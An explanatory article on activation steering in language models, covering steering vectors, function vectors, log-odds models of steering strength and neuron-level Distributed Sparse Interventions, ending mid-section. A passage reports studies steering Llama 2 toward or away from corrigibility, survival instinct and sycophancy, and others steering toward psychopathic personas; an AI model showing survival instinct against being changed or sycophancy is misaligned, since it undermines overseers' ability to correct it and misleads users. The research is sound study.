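# Steering language models along one global direction, and the nonlinear neuron effects it can miss

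## What activation steering adds to a model, and three meanings of "linear"

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs. A researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and the computation continues from there. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two more familiar techniques: fine-tuning changes a model's weights, prompting changes its input, and steering changes its activations. Steering is also easy to undo, because the model is the same as before once the vector is no longer added.

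Activation steering usually adds a single vector at a single layer. This vector is called a global direction because it is the same for every prompt. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, argue that this method misses too much. In their experiments, the effect of changing a neuron is not proportional to the strength of the change, varies from one neuron to the next, and does not simply add to the effect of changing another. They object that steering methods assume linearity, and much of the dispute is about what that word means.

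### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. For example, "cat" might become token number 1777 and then a list of numbers beginning with 0.41 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model Braun studied, the list has 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the network adds to.

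The network is a stack of layers, and each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line, which in words is:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Each block adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so whatever a block or a researcher adds at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 30, unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

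The attention block carries information from one token to another through several heads working in parallel. For a given token, each head uses products of activations to compute a weight for every token up to and including that one. It then takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens' residual streams and projects the result back to the width of the stream. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's residual stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function (in the simplest case, one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

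Modern models also normalize the stream, or rescale it to a standard size, before each block. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix. The result is a list of logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

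Researchers use "neuron" for different parts of a model, so a result about one kind of neuron may not apply to another. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for the numbers inside the feed-forward block, just after the nonlinear function, and use "units" or "dimensions" everywhere else. Ernst and colleagues use it for the coordinates of an attention head's output, before the head projects that output back to the stream. By their definition, Llama 3.2 (3B) has 86,016 neurons (28 layers × 24 heads × 128 coordinates) and Qwen 3 (8B) has 147,456.

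Ferrando and colleagues point out that applying a nonlinear function to each number separately makes the individual feed-forward coordinates special, because rotating them would change what the network computes. Between two matrix multiplications, you can rotate the coordinates and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output. A head's output sits between two such multiplications, with only a weighted average in the middle. The architecture therefore gives no reason for one coordinate of a head's output to mean anything on its own, though training might still have given it a meaning.

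Each neuron of either kind writes to the residual stream along its own fixed vector, one row of the block's output matrix, and its activation sets how much of that vector to write. Adding δ to a neuron's activation therefore adds δ times that vector to the stream, so intervening on a single neuron amounts to adding a small steering vector. (Gemma 3, one of the three models Ernst and colleagues used for their main task experiments, is an exception because it has an extra normalization after the attention block.) Neuron-level steering differs from the usual method in that the researcher intervenes in more places, possibly in many layers, and can set a different strength at each.

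### The steering vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the basic intervention as

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues obtained v from as little as one pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with insults, and the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful". They compare such vectors to "virtual bias terms", constants that the network adds regardless of its input. They chose the layer and the steering strength by trying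 different values.

Later work averages over many prompts. Braun used 250 pairs for each behaviour, where the two members of a pair are the same multiple-choice question with different answers filled in. To capture short-sightedness, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week; the positive example ends with the letter for taking the 10 dollars and the negative example with the letter for waiting. The steering vector is then

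v = mean activation on positive examples − mean activation on negative examples

Suppose the stream had three coordinates instead of 4,096. Two positive prompts give the activations (4, 1, 7) and (6, 3, 7), with mean (5, 2, 7). Two negative prompts give (1, 2, 7) and (3, 4, 5), with mean (2, 3, 6). The steering vector is the positive mean minus the negative mean, (3, −1, 1). If a new prompt produces h = (2, 2, 6), steering at strength 1 adds this vector once and gives (5, 1, 7). Steering at strength 2 adds it twice and gives (8, 0, 8).

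The subtraction matters because the two means can share large entries. The largest entry of the positive mean is the 7 in third place, but the negative mean has a 6 there, so that coordinate has little to do with the behaviour. Real activations show the same pattern. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) model each activation as a multiple of the wanted direction plus a constant offset plus noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the offset, which must be subtracted separately. When they averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories without subtracting anything, the same tokens were closest to all three vectors, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy vector was closest to "enchanted" and "mystical".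 On six simple tasks in GPT-J-6B, such as naming a country's capital, the same subtraction raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at the layer they report. The vectors in that test were a simple version of function vectors, which researchers build from attention-head outputs on worked examples of a task.

Some authors call these vectors "task vectors". The term also refers to a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before, which is a separate subject because it involves changing the network itself.

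### Representation, operation and effect

People who call steering "linear" may be making any of three claims.

One meaning of "linear" is about representation. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes concepts as directions in activation space, and how far an activation lies along a direction indicates how strongly that concept is present. Braun separates a weak version (some features are approximately like this) from a strong one (all or nearly all are), and considers the strong one "almost certainly false" for transformers. Braun also lists properties people may have in mind when they say a feature has a direction, including that the same direction works in every context and that different features have perpendicular directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. *A Survey on the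 Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a subspace version (all pairs of examples for a concept differ within one shared subspace), a measurement version (a linear classifier can read the concept off the activations) and an intervention version (adding a vector changes the concept). It also finds that a substantial share of earlier work assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools, including steering vectors.

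Another claim is about the operation, in which the researcher only adds αv, with v fixed in advance. This claim is true by construction, even if v is a vector of random numbers, so no experiment could refute it.

The remaining claim is that the intervention has a linear effect on the output of interest, f, such as the logit of the correct answer. This means that doubling α doubles the change in f, and that two interventions together change f by the sum of their separate effects. This is an empirical claim about every layer above the point of intervention.

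Ernst and colleagues conflate the last two meanings when they write that current methods assume approximately linear effects and cite as evidence that most methods look for directions in activation space. A method can use a direction without assuming that its effects are proportional to the steering strength. Turner and colleagues would have had less need to search for a good strength if they had expected the output to keep improving in proportion to it. Ostermann and colleagues say explicitly that steering needs places in the network where an addition has predictable consequences, but not perfect linearity. Still, Ernst and colleagues are right that a method that picks its vector from averages and then tunes one strength for the whole vector cannot correct for nonlinear effects inside the network.

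A toy case shows how the first two claims can hold exactly while the one about effects fails. Let the stream have two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and let the first be precisely the strength of concept A and the second precisely the strength of concept B. Representation could not be more linear. Above the stream sits one feed-forward neuron, and the output is

f = 2 × max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 3)

At h = (1, 1), f is 0. Steering towards concept A adds α to the first coordinate. The output is still 0 at α = 1, then rises to 2 at α = 2 and 4 at α = 3. The operation is the same addition each time, but the neuron stays off until the sum of the coordinates passes 3. Steering towards B, which adds to the second coordinate, behaves the same way. Adding 1 to both coordinates at once gives f = 2, even though adding 1 to either one alone leaves f at 0.

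Normalization has a similar effect even without neurons. Suppose we add α to the first coordinate of h = (0, 1) and then apply RMSNorm. The first coordinate becomes 1 when α is 1, about 1.26 when α is 2, and about 1.41 when α is 10, and it never exceeds the square root of 2. Once the steering vector dominates the residual stream, increasing α further only brings the normalized vector closer to the steering direction, without changing its length.

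Because the residual stream is a sum, v also reaches the unembedding matrix directly. If we ignore the final normalization, this direct part of the effect on the logits is proportional to α. How linear the whole effect looks in practice depends on how much of it is direct and how much passes through the blocks in between.

It also depends on what one measures. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a single matrix maps the hidden vector to the logits, so every logit shifts in exact proportion to α. They prove that if this model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its simple training data, the probability of most tokens still rises to a single peak and then falls as α increases. This happens because the tokens compete in the softmax. Suppose three tokens have logits 2α − 4, α and 2, all of which are linear in α. The second token has a probability of about 12% at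 α = 0, where the third has a higher logit. Its probability rises to 58% at α = 3, then returns to 12% at α = 6 because the first token has overtaken it. Log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence) stay linear when there are only two candidates, since they then equal the difference between the two logits, but they can curve when there are three or more. A curved plot of probability against α is therefore weak evidence of nonlinearity inside the network.

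Steering can also have no effect even when a concept is present in the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports tests that added mean-difference vectors to activations on prompts calling for a different answer, then measured the change in the target token's probability. For some concepts, steering did nothing even though the activations contained the information in a nonlinear form. The paper attributes this to the mean-difference direction not being aligned with the directions that the unembedding matrix turns into logits.

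### Heterogeneity, nonlinear effects and interactions

To compare experiments one needs a notation for effects. Let f be the logit of the correct next token and a the activation of one neuron on a given prompt. Ernst and colleagues define the effect of adding δ to that neuron as

E(δ) = f(with a + δ in place of a) − f(with a unchanged)

Heterogeneity means that the same change has different effects on different neurons. With subscripts for two neurons:

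E₁(δ) ≠ E₂(δ)

Some neurons can help and others hurt even if the model is completely linear. If f = 3a₁ − 2a₂, raising the first neuron by one adds 3 to the output, and raising the second by one subtracts 2. A steering vector can also treat neurons differently, because it has a separate entry for every coordinate. The vector (3, −1, 1) raises the first coordinate three times as much as it lowers the second. But a global direction cannot change those proportions from one prompt to the next, or from one strength to another.

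A nonlinear effect is a failure of proportion within a single intervention. For some multiplier c,

E(cδ) ≠ c × E(δ)

An interaction is what remains of a joint effect after one subtracts the separate effects:

E(δ₁, δ₂) − E(δ₁) − E(δ₂) ≠ 0

Nonlinear effects and interactions can occur separately. If f = a₁² + a₂², both neurons have nonlinear effects but don't interact. If f = a₁ × a₂, the neurons interact, even though each one's effect is proportional to its activation when the other is held fixed. An experimenter who varies one neuron at a time and sees straight lines therefore can't conclude that the effects will add.

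Measuring E exactly takes one run of the model for every neuron and every strength, which for the 86,016 neurons of Llama 3.2 (3B) is a lot of runs. Researchers therefore estimate it. A Taylor expansion writes the output near the current activation as a series in δ:

f(a + δ) = f(a) + f′(a) × δ + ½ f″(a) × δ² + …

where f′ is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a starts to move, and f″ is the rate at which that gradient itself changes. The first-order estimate keeps the gradient term and drops the rest:

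E(δ) ≈ f′(a) × δ

A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all neurons on a prompt. For δ, Ernst and colleagues start from the neuron's mean activation on prompts where the model performs the task minus its mean on prompts where the model does not, which is the mean-difference method applied to one coordinate. The estimate closely resembles one used in activation patching, where the experimenter replaces an activation with its value from another run instead of adding to it.

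This first-order estimate is proportional to δ, and the estimate for changing two neurons is the sum of their separate estimates. In the toy case with the threshold at 3, the gradient at the starting point is zero, so the estimate is zero at any strength, although the true effect at strength 3 is 4.

Ernst and colleagues work through a case where the error is smaller and easier to trace. A first neuron receives a number x, two further neurons copy it, and the output f is the product of the two copies, so f = x². When x = 3, the output is 9. Adding 1 to the first neuron makes both copies 4 and the output 16, an effect of 7, where the first-order estimate is 6. Adding 2 to one of the copies instead gives 5 × 3 = 15, an effect of 6, which matches the first-order estimate exactly. Making both changes at once gives 6 × 4 = 24, a joint effect of 15. The first-order estimates sum to only 12, and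 the separate effects sum to 13. The interaction is the remaining 2, which equals the product of the two changes, 1 × 2.

One could in principle compute the missing terms, but 86,016 neurons form about 3.7 billion pairs, and Ernst and colleagues consider this infeasible. They instead apply one change, recompute the gradient at the new point, and then estimate the effect of the next change. In the example, once the 2 has been added to one copy, the gradient at the first neuron is 8 instead of 6. The running total becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which includes the interaction. It is 1 below the true value of 15 only because it omits the curvature of the first neuron's own effect.

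## The view that one global direction is enough

The first steering results used none of this arithmetic. Turner and colleagues built a vector for the topic of weddings from one pair of prompts and added it to the residual stream of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

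Researchers who steer along one global direction seldom make claims about neurons, but their method implies that one direction works for a behaviour on every prompt, and that the steering strength sets how much of the behaviour appears. It also implies that steering doesn't require knowing how individual neurons may differ.

### From one pair of prompts to many concepts

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is unreliable because it also captures every other difference between them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) object that activation addition does not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. They instead average the difference in activations at the answer letter over hundreds of multiple-choice pairs, of the kind Braun later used. They then add the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt.

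In Llama 2 13B Chat they steered seven behaviours at strengths −1 and +1, and scored each by the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour on 50 new questions. Corrigibility, meaning here that the model consents to people changing it, scored 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. The corresponding scores for survival instinct were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.28. Sycophancy was the only behaviour whose score fell when they added its vector, from 0.63 to 0.60. Steering also added to the effect of written instructions. Instructions to be corrigible raised the corrigibility score to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93.

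Although the vectors came from single-letter answers, they also affected free-form answers. When asked about eating only dessert, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and recommended a balanced diet with the vector subtracted. Text quality fell at larger steering strengths, so Panickssery and colleagues used a moderate range.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, widened the set of concepts to include human languages, programming languages, science subjects and Shakespearean English. They need as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, which need not be paired. At each layer they train a nonlinear predictor to tell from the activations whether a prompt belongs to the concept. For every training prompt they compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to the activations, multiply it by its own transpose, and average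 the resulting matrices. The top eigenvector of the averaged matrix is the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive. They use the averaged matrix to retrain the predictor with more weight on the sensitive directions, and repeat the process.

To steer, they add each layer's top eigenvector at every token, scaled by a single coefficient. "One direction" here means one per layer, fixed across prompts. They also steer towards two concepts at once by adding a weighted sum of the two concepts' vectors at each layer, for instance to get dishonest answers in verse.

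The nonlinear predictor may matter less than its prominence suggests. On HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinated answers, the pipeline reached 93.8% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's activations with nonlinear predictors throughout, and 92.9% with ordinary linear regression throughout. GPT-4o, prompted to judge the answers, reached 65.2%. The small gap between the two versions of the pipeline fits the one-direction view, because it suggests that most of the usable information lies along straight directions.

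Detecting a concept and producing it can still require different directions. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to a stream with two coordinates, and an unrelated property, such as formality, adds varying multiples of (1, 1). A good detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the formality, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding one unit of the concept alone requires (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) instead adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of formality. Beaglehole and colleagues take their steering vectors from the gradients of a detector, so the vectors could also change unrelated properties, and high detection accuracy can't rule this out. However, they report that their vectors can steer some concepts that earlier contrastive methods could not.

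### Function vectors

The vectors described so far set a tone, a topic or an attitude. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a vector can also make a model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They started from in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from worked examples in its prompt.

They start with 100 prompts per task, each with ten worked examples and a new query. At the last token, they record what every attention head writes to the residual stream and average each head's output over the prompts. They use the outputs after projection to the width of the stream, so those from different layers can be added together.

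Next they find the heads that carry the task. They spoil the worked examples by shuffling the answers, run the model on the spoiled prompt, and overwrite the output of one head with its average from the good prompts. The score of the head is

p(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − p(correct answer, without replacement)

This is activation patching with an average in place of a single recorded activation. Todd and colleagues average the score over 25 spoiled prompts for each of 18 tasks, then keep the ten best of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and use those ten for every task. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. They add it to the stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the network (layer 9 in GPT-J).

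The vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no worked examples in the prompt. In Llama 2 (70B), using 100 heads, it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector also works in prompts that don't look like the original examples. Given "When I think of the word x, it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

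Adding the average of the whole residual stream over the same prompts gave 9.5% instead of 57.5%. A fixed vector was therefore enough, but only after a search for which of the model's components to include in it. The search also scores heads one at a time, so it would miss two heads that matter only in combination. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a selection method that takes less computation, based on how far each head's behaviour on a task deviates from a mean-field description. It needs no spoiled prompts, and at least seven of the ten selected heads stay the same when the extraction prompts change.

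Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result without choosing attention heads. Their prompts contained example pairs such as "Apple → Red", followed by a query and a final arrow. They ran the model on the examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on just the real query and an arrow, replacing the arrow's vector with the saved one. Across 18 tasks, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the model without examples or the vector reached only 10–20%. When they left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another, the model mostly performed the inserted task. For example, given past-tense examples and a vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

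That is good evidence that one vector can specify a simple task, but weaker evidence for steering by addition. Hendel and colleagues replace the stream at that token, so they have no strength to vary, and none of the old activation remains to combine with the vector. They limit their claim to simple tasks with one-token answers and expect that harder tasks may need more than one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector forms as a linear combination of the worked examples.

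Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers nonlinear computation in the layers above the one where it is added. On this account, one direction is enough because the rest of the network performs the nonlinear computation. Their antonym vector turns "big" into "small" and also "small" into "big". A fixed offset in the space of word vectors could not do both, because adding it twice would lead back to the start, which is possible only if the offset is zero. The vector's effect also drops to nearly nothing when they add it in the late layers, where a vector that directly raised the scores of the right words should still work.

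### Straight in log-odds, curved in probability

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give the best available reply to the objection that steering ignores nonlinear effects. They accept that behaviour follows a curve as steering strength changes, and they predict the curve's shape from a linear model.

Suppose that at the steered layer the log-odds of a behaviour are a linear function of the residual stream h:

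L(h) = w·h + k

Here w is a fixed vector, k is a constant, and w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the products. Adding the steering vector v at strength α gives

L(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v) + k = L(h) + aα, where a = w·v

Every unit of strength adds the same amount a to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. To recover the probability p, start from the definition of log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) = L. Exponentiating both sides and solving for p gives

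p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

which is the S-shaped logistic curve. Take a behaviour whose log-odds are −2 without steering, and let a be 1.5:

| Strength | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 92% |

The log-odds rise by 1.5 each time, but the probability rises by 26 points, then 35, then 19.

Bigelow and colleagues read this in Bayesian terms. Log-odds after seeing evidence are the log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence, and they treat steering as a shift in the first term and worked examples in the prompt as the second. Their full model is

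L = b + aα + γN^β

where N is the number of worked examples, b is the starting point, γ sets the weight of the examples, and β is below 1, so that each further example counts for less. The model predicts where behaviour tips over. With b = −2, a = 1.5, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, and a model steered at strength 1 needs a single one.

For their main test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement, using five personas such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They steered at layer 12 and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 sampled prompts for each combination of steering strength and context length. They then fitted the four constants to 725 averages per persona (29 strengths times 25 context lengths). For strengths held out of the fit, predicted and measured values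 correlated at r = 0.98. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.96 for a sentiment task with three possible answers, and 0.87 for personas that the model adopts readily, such as an interest in science.

This is a close fit for such a small model, but the 0.98 covers the whole grid of strengths and context lengths. Much of the variation comes from the worked examples, which push the probability close to 1 regardless of steering, so the figure doesn't measure how linear the response to steering strength is. Averaging over prompts also hides any variation between them. The derivation assumes the linear readout, so the evidence for it has to come from the fit.

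The S-curve also held only over a limited range of steering strengths, from −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. On an S-curve, the probability should approach 1 as strength grows, but past these limits it fell back towards 0.5, even with many worked examples in the prompt. This may be because the persona's answer is "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so a network whose answer no longer depends on the question will average exactly 0.5. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

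Panickssery and colleagues report scores that allow a rough check of the linear model on different data. Their corrigibility scores under negative, zero and positive steering are 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83, which correspond to log-odds of −0.20, 0.28 and 1.59. The step up from zero steering is 1.30 and the step down is 0.48, but the linear model requires equal steps. In five of their seven behaviours, the step up is more than twice the step down. This does not refute the model, because averaging over questions with different starting points can produce unequal steps even if each question follows the model exactly. But it does show that a good fit on persona questions need not carry over to other behaviours.

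### The practical case

Even someone who doubts the linear model might use a single vector, because making one can take little data and compute. Turner and colleagues need only two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues can make a vector in under five minutes on one GPU, using only forward passes, whereas fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two GPUs. Function vectors take more compute at first, since ranking the attention heads of GPT-J takes about 200,000 patched runs (448 heads × 25 prompts × 18 tasks). After that, making a vector for a new task takes only 100 prompts. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the function-vector method to other kinds of task prompt, so worked examples are not essential.

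Ostermann and colleagues rate steering by mean differences as efficient in both compute and data. They find mixed evidence on how well it generalizes and whether several such interventions combine well.

A single global direction is also easy to tune, because the only settings are the strength and the layer. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically works in one layer or a few. The safe range of strengths also differs from concept to concept. Even so, a sweep of ten strengths at each of 30 layers covers only 300 settings. A similar sweep could not set a separate strength for each neuron, even in a small model.

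### What the view predicts about neurons

The linear model makes definite predictions about neurons, although its holders seldom spell them out. Let u be the fixed vector along which a neuron writes to the residual stream. If the log-odds are linear in the stream at that layer, adding δ to the neuron's activation changes them by

E(δ) = δ × (w·u)

and the effect of changing two neurons is

E(δ₁, δ₂) = δ₁ × (w·u₁) + δ₂ × (w·u₂)

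On this view, neurons may differ in their effects because w·u varies between them, but each neuron's effect should be proportional to the strength of the change, and the effects of two neurons should add. This prediction should hold best for small changes to one or two neurons, which move the residual stream far less than a full steering vector does. Curved effects from single neurons at modest strengths would therefore be stronger evidence against the linear model than curvature that appears only at extreme strengths.

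Any such test has to use log-odds, because effects that simply add in log-odds can seem to interact when measured in probability. Take two interventions that each add 1.5 to log-odds of −2. Each alone raises the probability by 26 points, but together they raise it by 61, which is 9 more than the sum of their separate effects. This objection doesn't apply to Ernst and colleagues, who measure effects on the logit of the correct token rather than on its probability. A defender can only reply that a single logit is not a log-odds either. If every logit changes nonlinearly by the same amount, the differences between them remain linear and the nonlinearity doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

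A more cautious defender could claim only that log-odds change linearly along the steering vector, and say nothing about other directions. This is consistent with interactions elsewhere: if the output is h₁ + h₂ × h₃, steering along the first coordinate has a linear effect even though the other two interact. But the defender would then have to give up the linear readout from which Bigelow and colleagues derived the curve, and could no longer make any predictions about neurons. Bigelow and colleagues leave open whether intervening on specific neurons in the effective layers would have predictable results.

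Todd and colleagues claim even less. If a function vector acts as a trigger, part of it may have no effect until enough of the rest is present, so curved effects and interactions among neurons would not be surprising. Their experiments with sums of function vectors gave mixed results. To make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, they added the vector for copying the last item to the vector for giving the first item's capital, then subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The resulting vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from the task and 32% for ten worked examples. The same construction for translating the last word into French scored 6%, compared with 16% for the direct vector and 45% for worked examples.

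## The view that neurons must be set individually and together

Summing function vectors works reliably only if the computations they trigger do not interfere with each other. Ernst and colleagues argue that interference is common, and that a steering method should therefore choose neurons as a set and give each its own strength. Their method, Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), changes between 8 and 2,048 neurons across a model's layers.

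They attribute three assumptions to existing methods: that an effective intervention must change every neuron in a layer or attention head, that tasks are directions that can be added together, and that a first-order estimate is enough to find an intervention whose effect grows roughly in proportion to its strength. These assumptions fit some methods better than others. A mean-difference vector changes every coordinate only because two averages are almost never exactly equal, and a researcher can use one without believing that every change is necessary. Turner, Panickssery and their colleagues don't use gradients to estimate effects. The first-order assumption does fit attribution methods, which rank the parts of a model by gradient, and DSI itself starts from such a ranking.

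The claim about neurons can be right whatever earlier researchers assumed. Ernst and colleagues support it with measurements on Llama 3.2 (3B), in which the logit of the correct answer changes nonlinearly as they strengthen single neurons, and pairs of neurons work best at unequal strengths.

### Where additivity breaks down

Activation functions, gates, attention and normalization can all make the joint effect of several changes differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the toy case with a threshold at 3, the activation function kept the neuron off until both changes arrived. Normalization divides the stream by its overall size, so every addition shrinks the contribution of all the others.

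Gates and attention multiply activations. In most current models, each feed-forward neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, only one of which has passed through the activation function. Suppose the two numbers are 2 and 1, so the neuron's activation is 2. If one intervention in a lower layer raises the 2 to 3, the activation rises by 1. If a different intervention raises the 1 to 3 instead, the activation rises by 4. Both interventions together give 3 × 3 = 9, a rise of 7 rather than the 5 expected from adding their separate effects.

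An attention head computes its weights from products of activations, then multiplies each weight by a value vector. If a head puts a weight of 0.5 on a value of 2, it contributes 1. Raising the weight to 0.75 adds 0.5, raising the value to 4 adds 1, and doing both adds 2, which is 0.5 more than the two separate increases combined.

The residual stream adds together two interventions made at the same layer, so they interact only once a later component takes both as input.

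### The toy model at smaller strengths

Ernst and colleagues' toy model is the product from the first section, in which a first neuron receives x, two others copy its value, and the output is the product of the copies. In one example, x = 1 and 0.5 is added to both the first neuron and one of the copies.

| Intervention | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron alone | 1.5 × 1.5 − 1 | 1.25 |
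| One copy alone | 1.5 × 1 − 1 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 2 × 1.5 − 1 | 2.00 |
| First-order estimate for both | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 | 1.50 |

The estimate misses 0.5, a quarter of the true effect. Half of that comes from the interaction (0.5 × 0.5) and half from the curvature of the first neuron's own effect (0.5²). Both terms grow with the square of the strength, so the estimate gets worse as the interventions get stronger. It misses 14% of the effect at strength 0.25 and 40% at strength 1.

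As before, recomputing the gradient after changing the copy recovers the interaction but not the curvature: the gradient at the first neuron rises from 2 to 2.5, and the total estimate from 1.5 to 1.75. (The two separate effects also sum to 1.75, but that is a coincidence: their sum includes the curvature and leaves out the interaction.)

Smaller steps recover the curvature too. If you make both changes a tenth at a time and recompute the gradient before each step, the estimates add up to 1.95, and this sum approaches 2 as the steps get smaller. An optimiser that runs the real model after every step doesn't need the sum, since it can read the true output directly. The toy model therefore gives a reason to search step by step, but we would have to measure a real network to know how large its missing terms are.

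Interactions are a reason to set neurons together, and the reason to set them individually is that their effects can peak at different strengths. Suppose two neurons don't interact, and that multiplying their usual changes by s has the effects 4s − s² and 8s − s². The best multipliers are 2 and 4, with a total effect of 20. The best shared multiplier is 3, with an only slightly lower total of 18. Now suppose a third neuron, whose effect is −3s, also ranked high enough to be included. With one multiplier for all three, the best total is about 10, whereas with separate multipliers it is still 20, because the third neuron's multiplier can be set to 0. In this example, leaving out the harmful neuron matters more than tuning the helpful ones separately.

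### How DSI chooses its neurons

DSI starts from a set of input-output pairs, such as English words and their French translations. From half the pairs, Ernst and colleagues build 100 prompts with ten worked examples each and 100 prompts with none. At the last token, they record every coordinate of every attention head's output. For each neuron, they compute d, its mean activation on the prompts with examples minus its mean activation on the prompts without them.

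DSI then computes g, the gradient of the correct token's logit with respect to the neuron, averaged over the bare prompts. The product g × d estimates the effect on that logit of moving the neuron by d, its usual difference. DSI sets the multiplier s to 1 for the n neurons with the largest estimates and to 0 for all the others.

These are only starting values. With n = 2 and three neurons, an invented run might go like this:

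| Neuron | d | g | Estimate | Starting s | Refined s | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Refinement has replaced B with C and given the two remaining neurons different multipliers. There are about 7 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 8 neurons from the 86,016 in Llama 3.2 (3B), too many to try. Ernst and colleagues instead use an optimiser called ZeroFPR, which can work under a limit on the number of nonzero values. In outline, each step moves the multipliers in the direction that raises the logit of the correct token, then keeps the n largest and sets the rest to zero. Neurons can enter and leave the set as the gradient changes. The optimiser takes up to 50 steps, and Ernst and colleagues run it ten times from different starting values in case it gets stuck. A substantial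 fraction of the neurons it selects were not in the top n of the first-order ranking.

The multiplier acts on d, so a neuron that usually moves a lot also moves a lot in the search. But if d is zero, the amount added is zero for any multiplier, however strongly the neuron affects the answer. The search would therefore miss a neuron that the worked examples push up on half the prompts and down on the other half, because those changes would average out. DSI inherits this limitation from the mean-difference method.

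Ernst and colleagues use software that centres the unembedding matrix, which makes the logits average to zero over the vocabulary. The optimiser therefore can't maximise a single logit by raising all of them equally, which would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Centring also weakens a possible objection to their measurements from defenders of the linear view, that one logit may respond nonlinearly only because all the logits do so together. The logits of a few competing tokens could still rise along with that of the correct one.

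### The modified gradient

Gradients in deep networks can change erratically between nearby points, so Ernst and colleagues modify only the backward pass. Their rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods for tracing an output back to the parts of a network that produced it.

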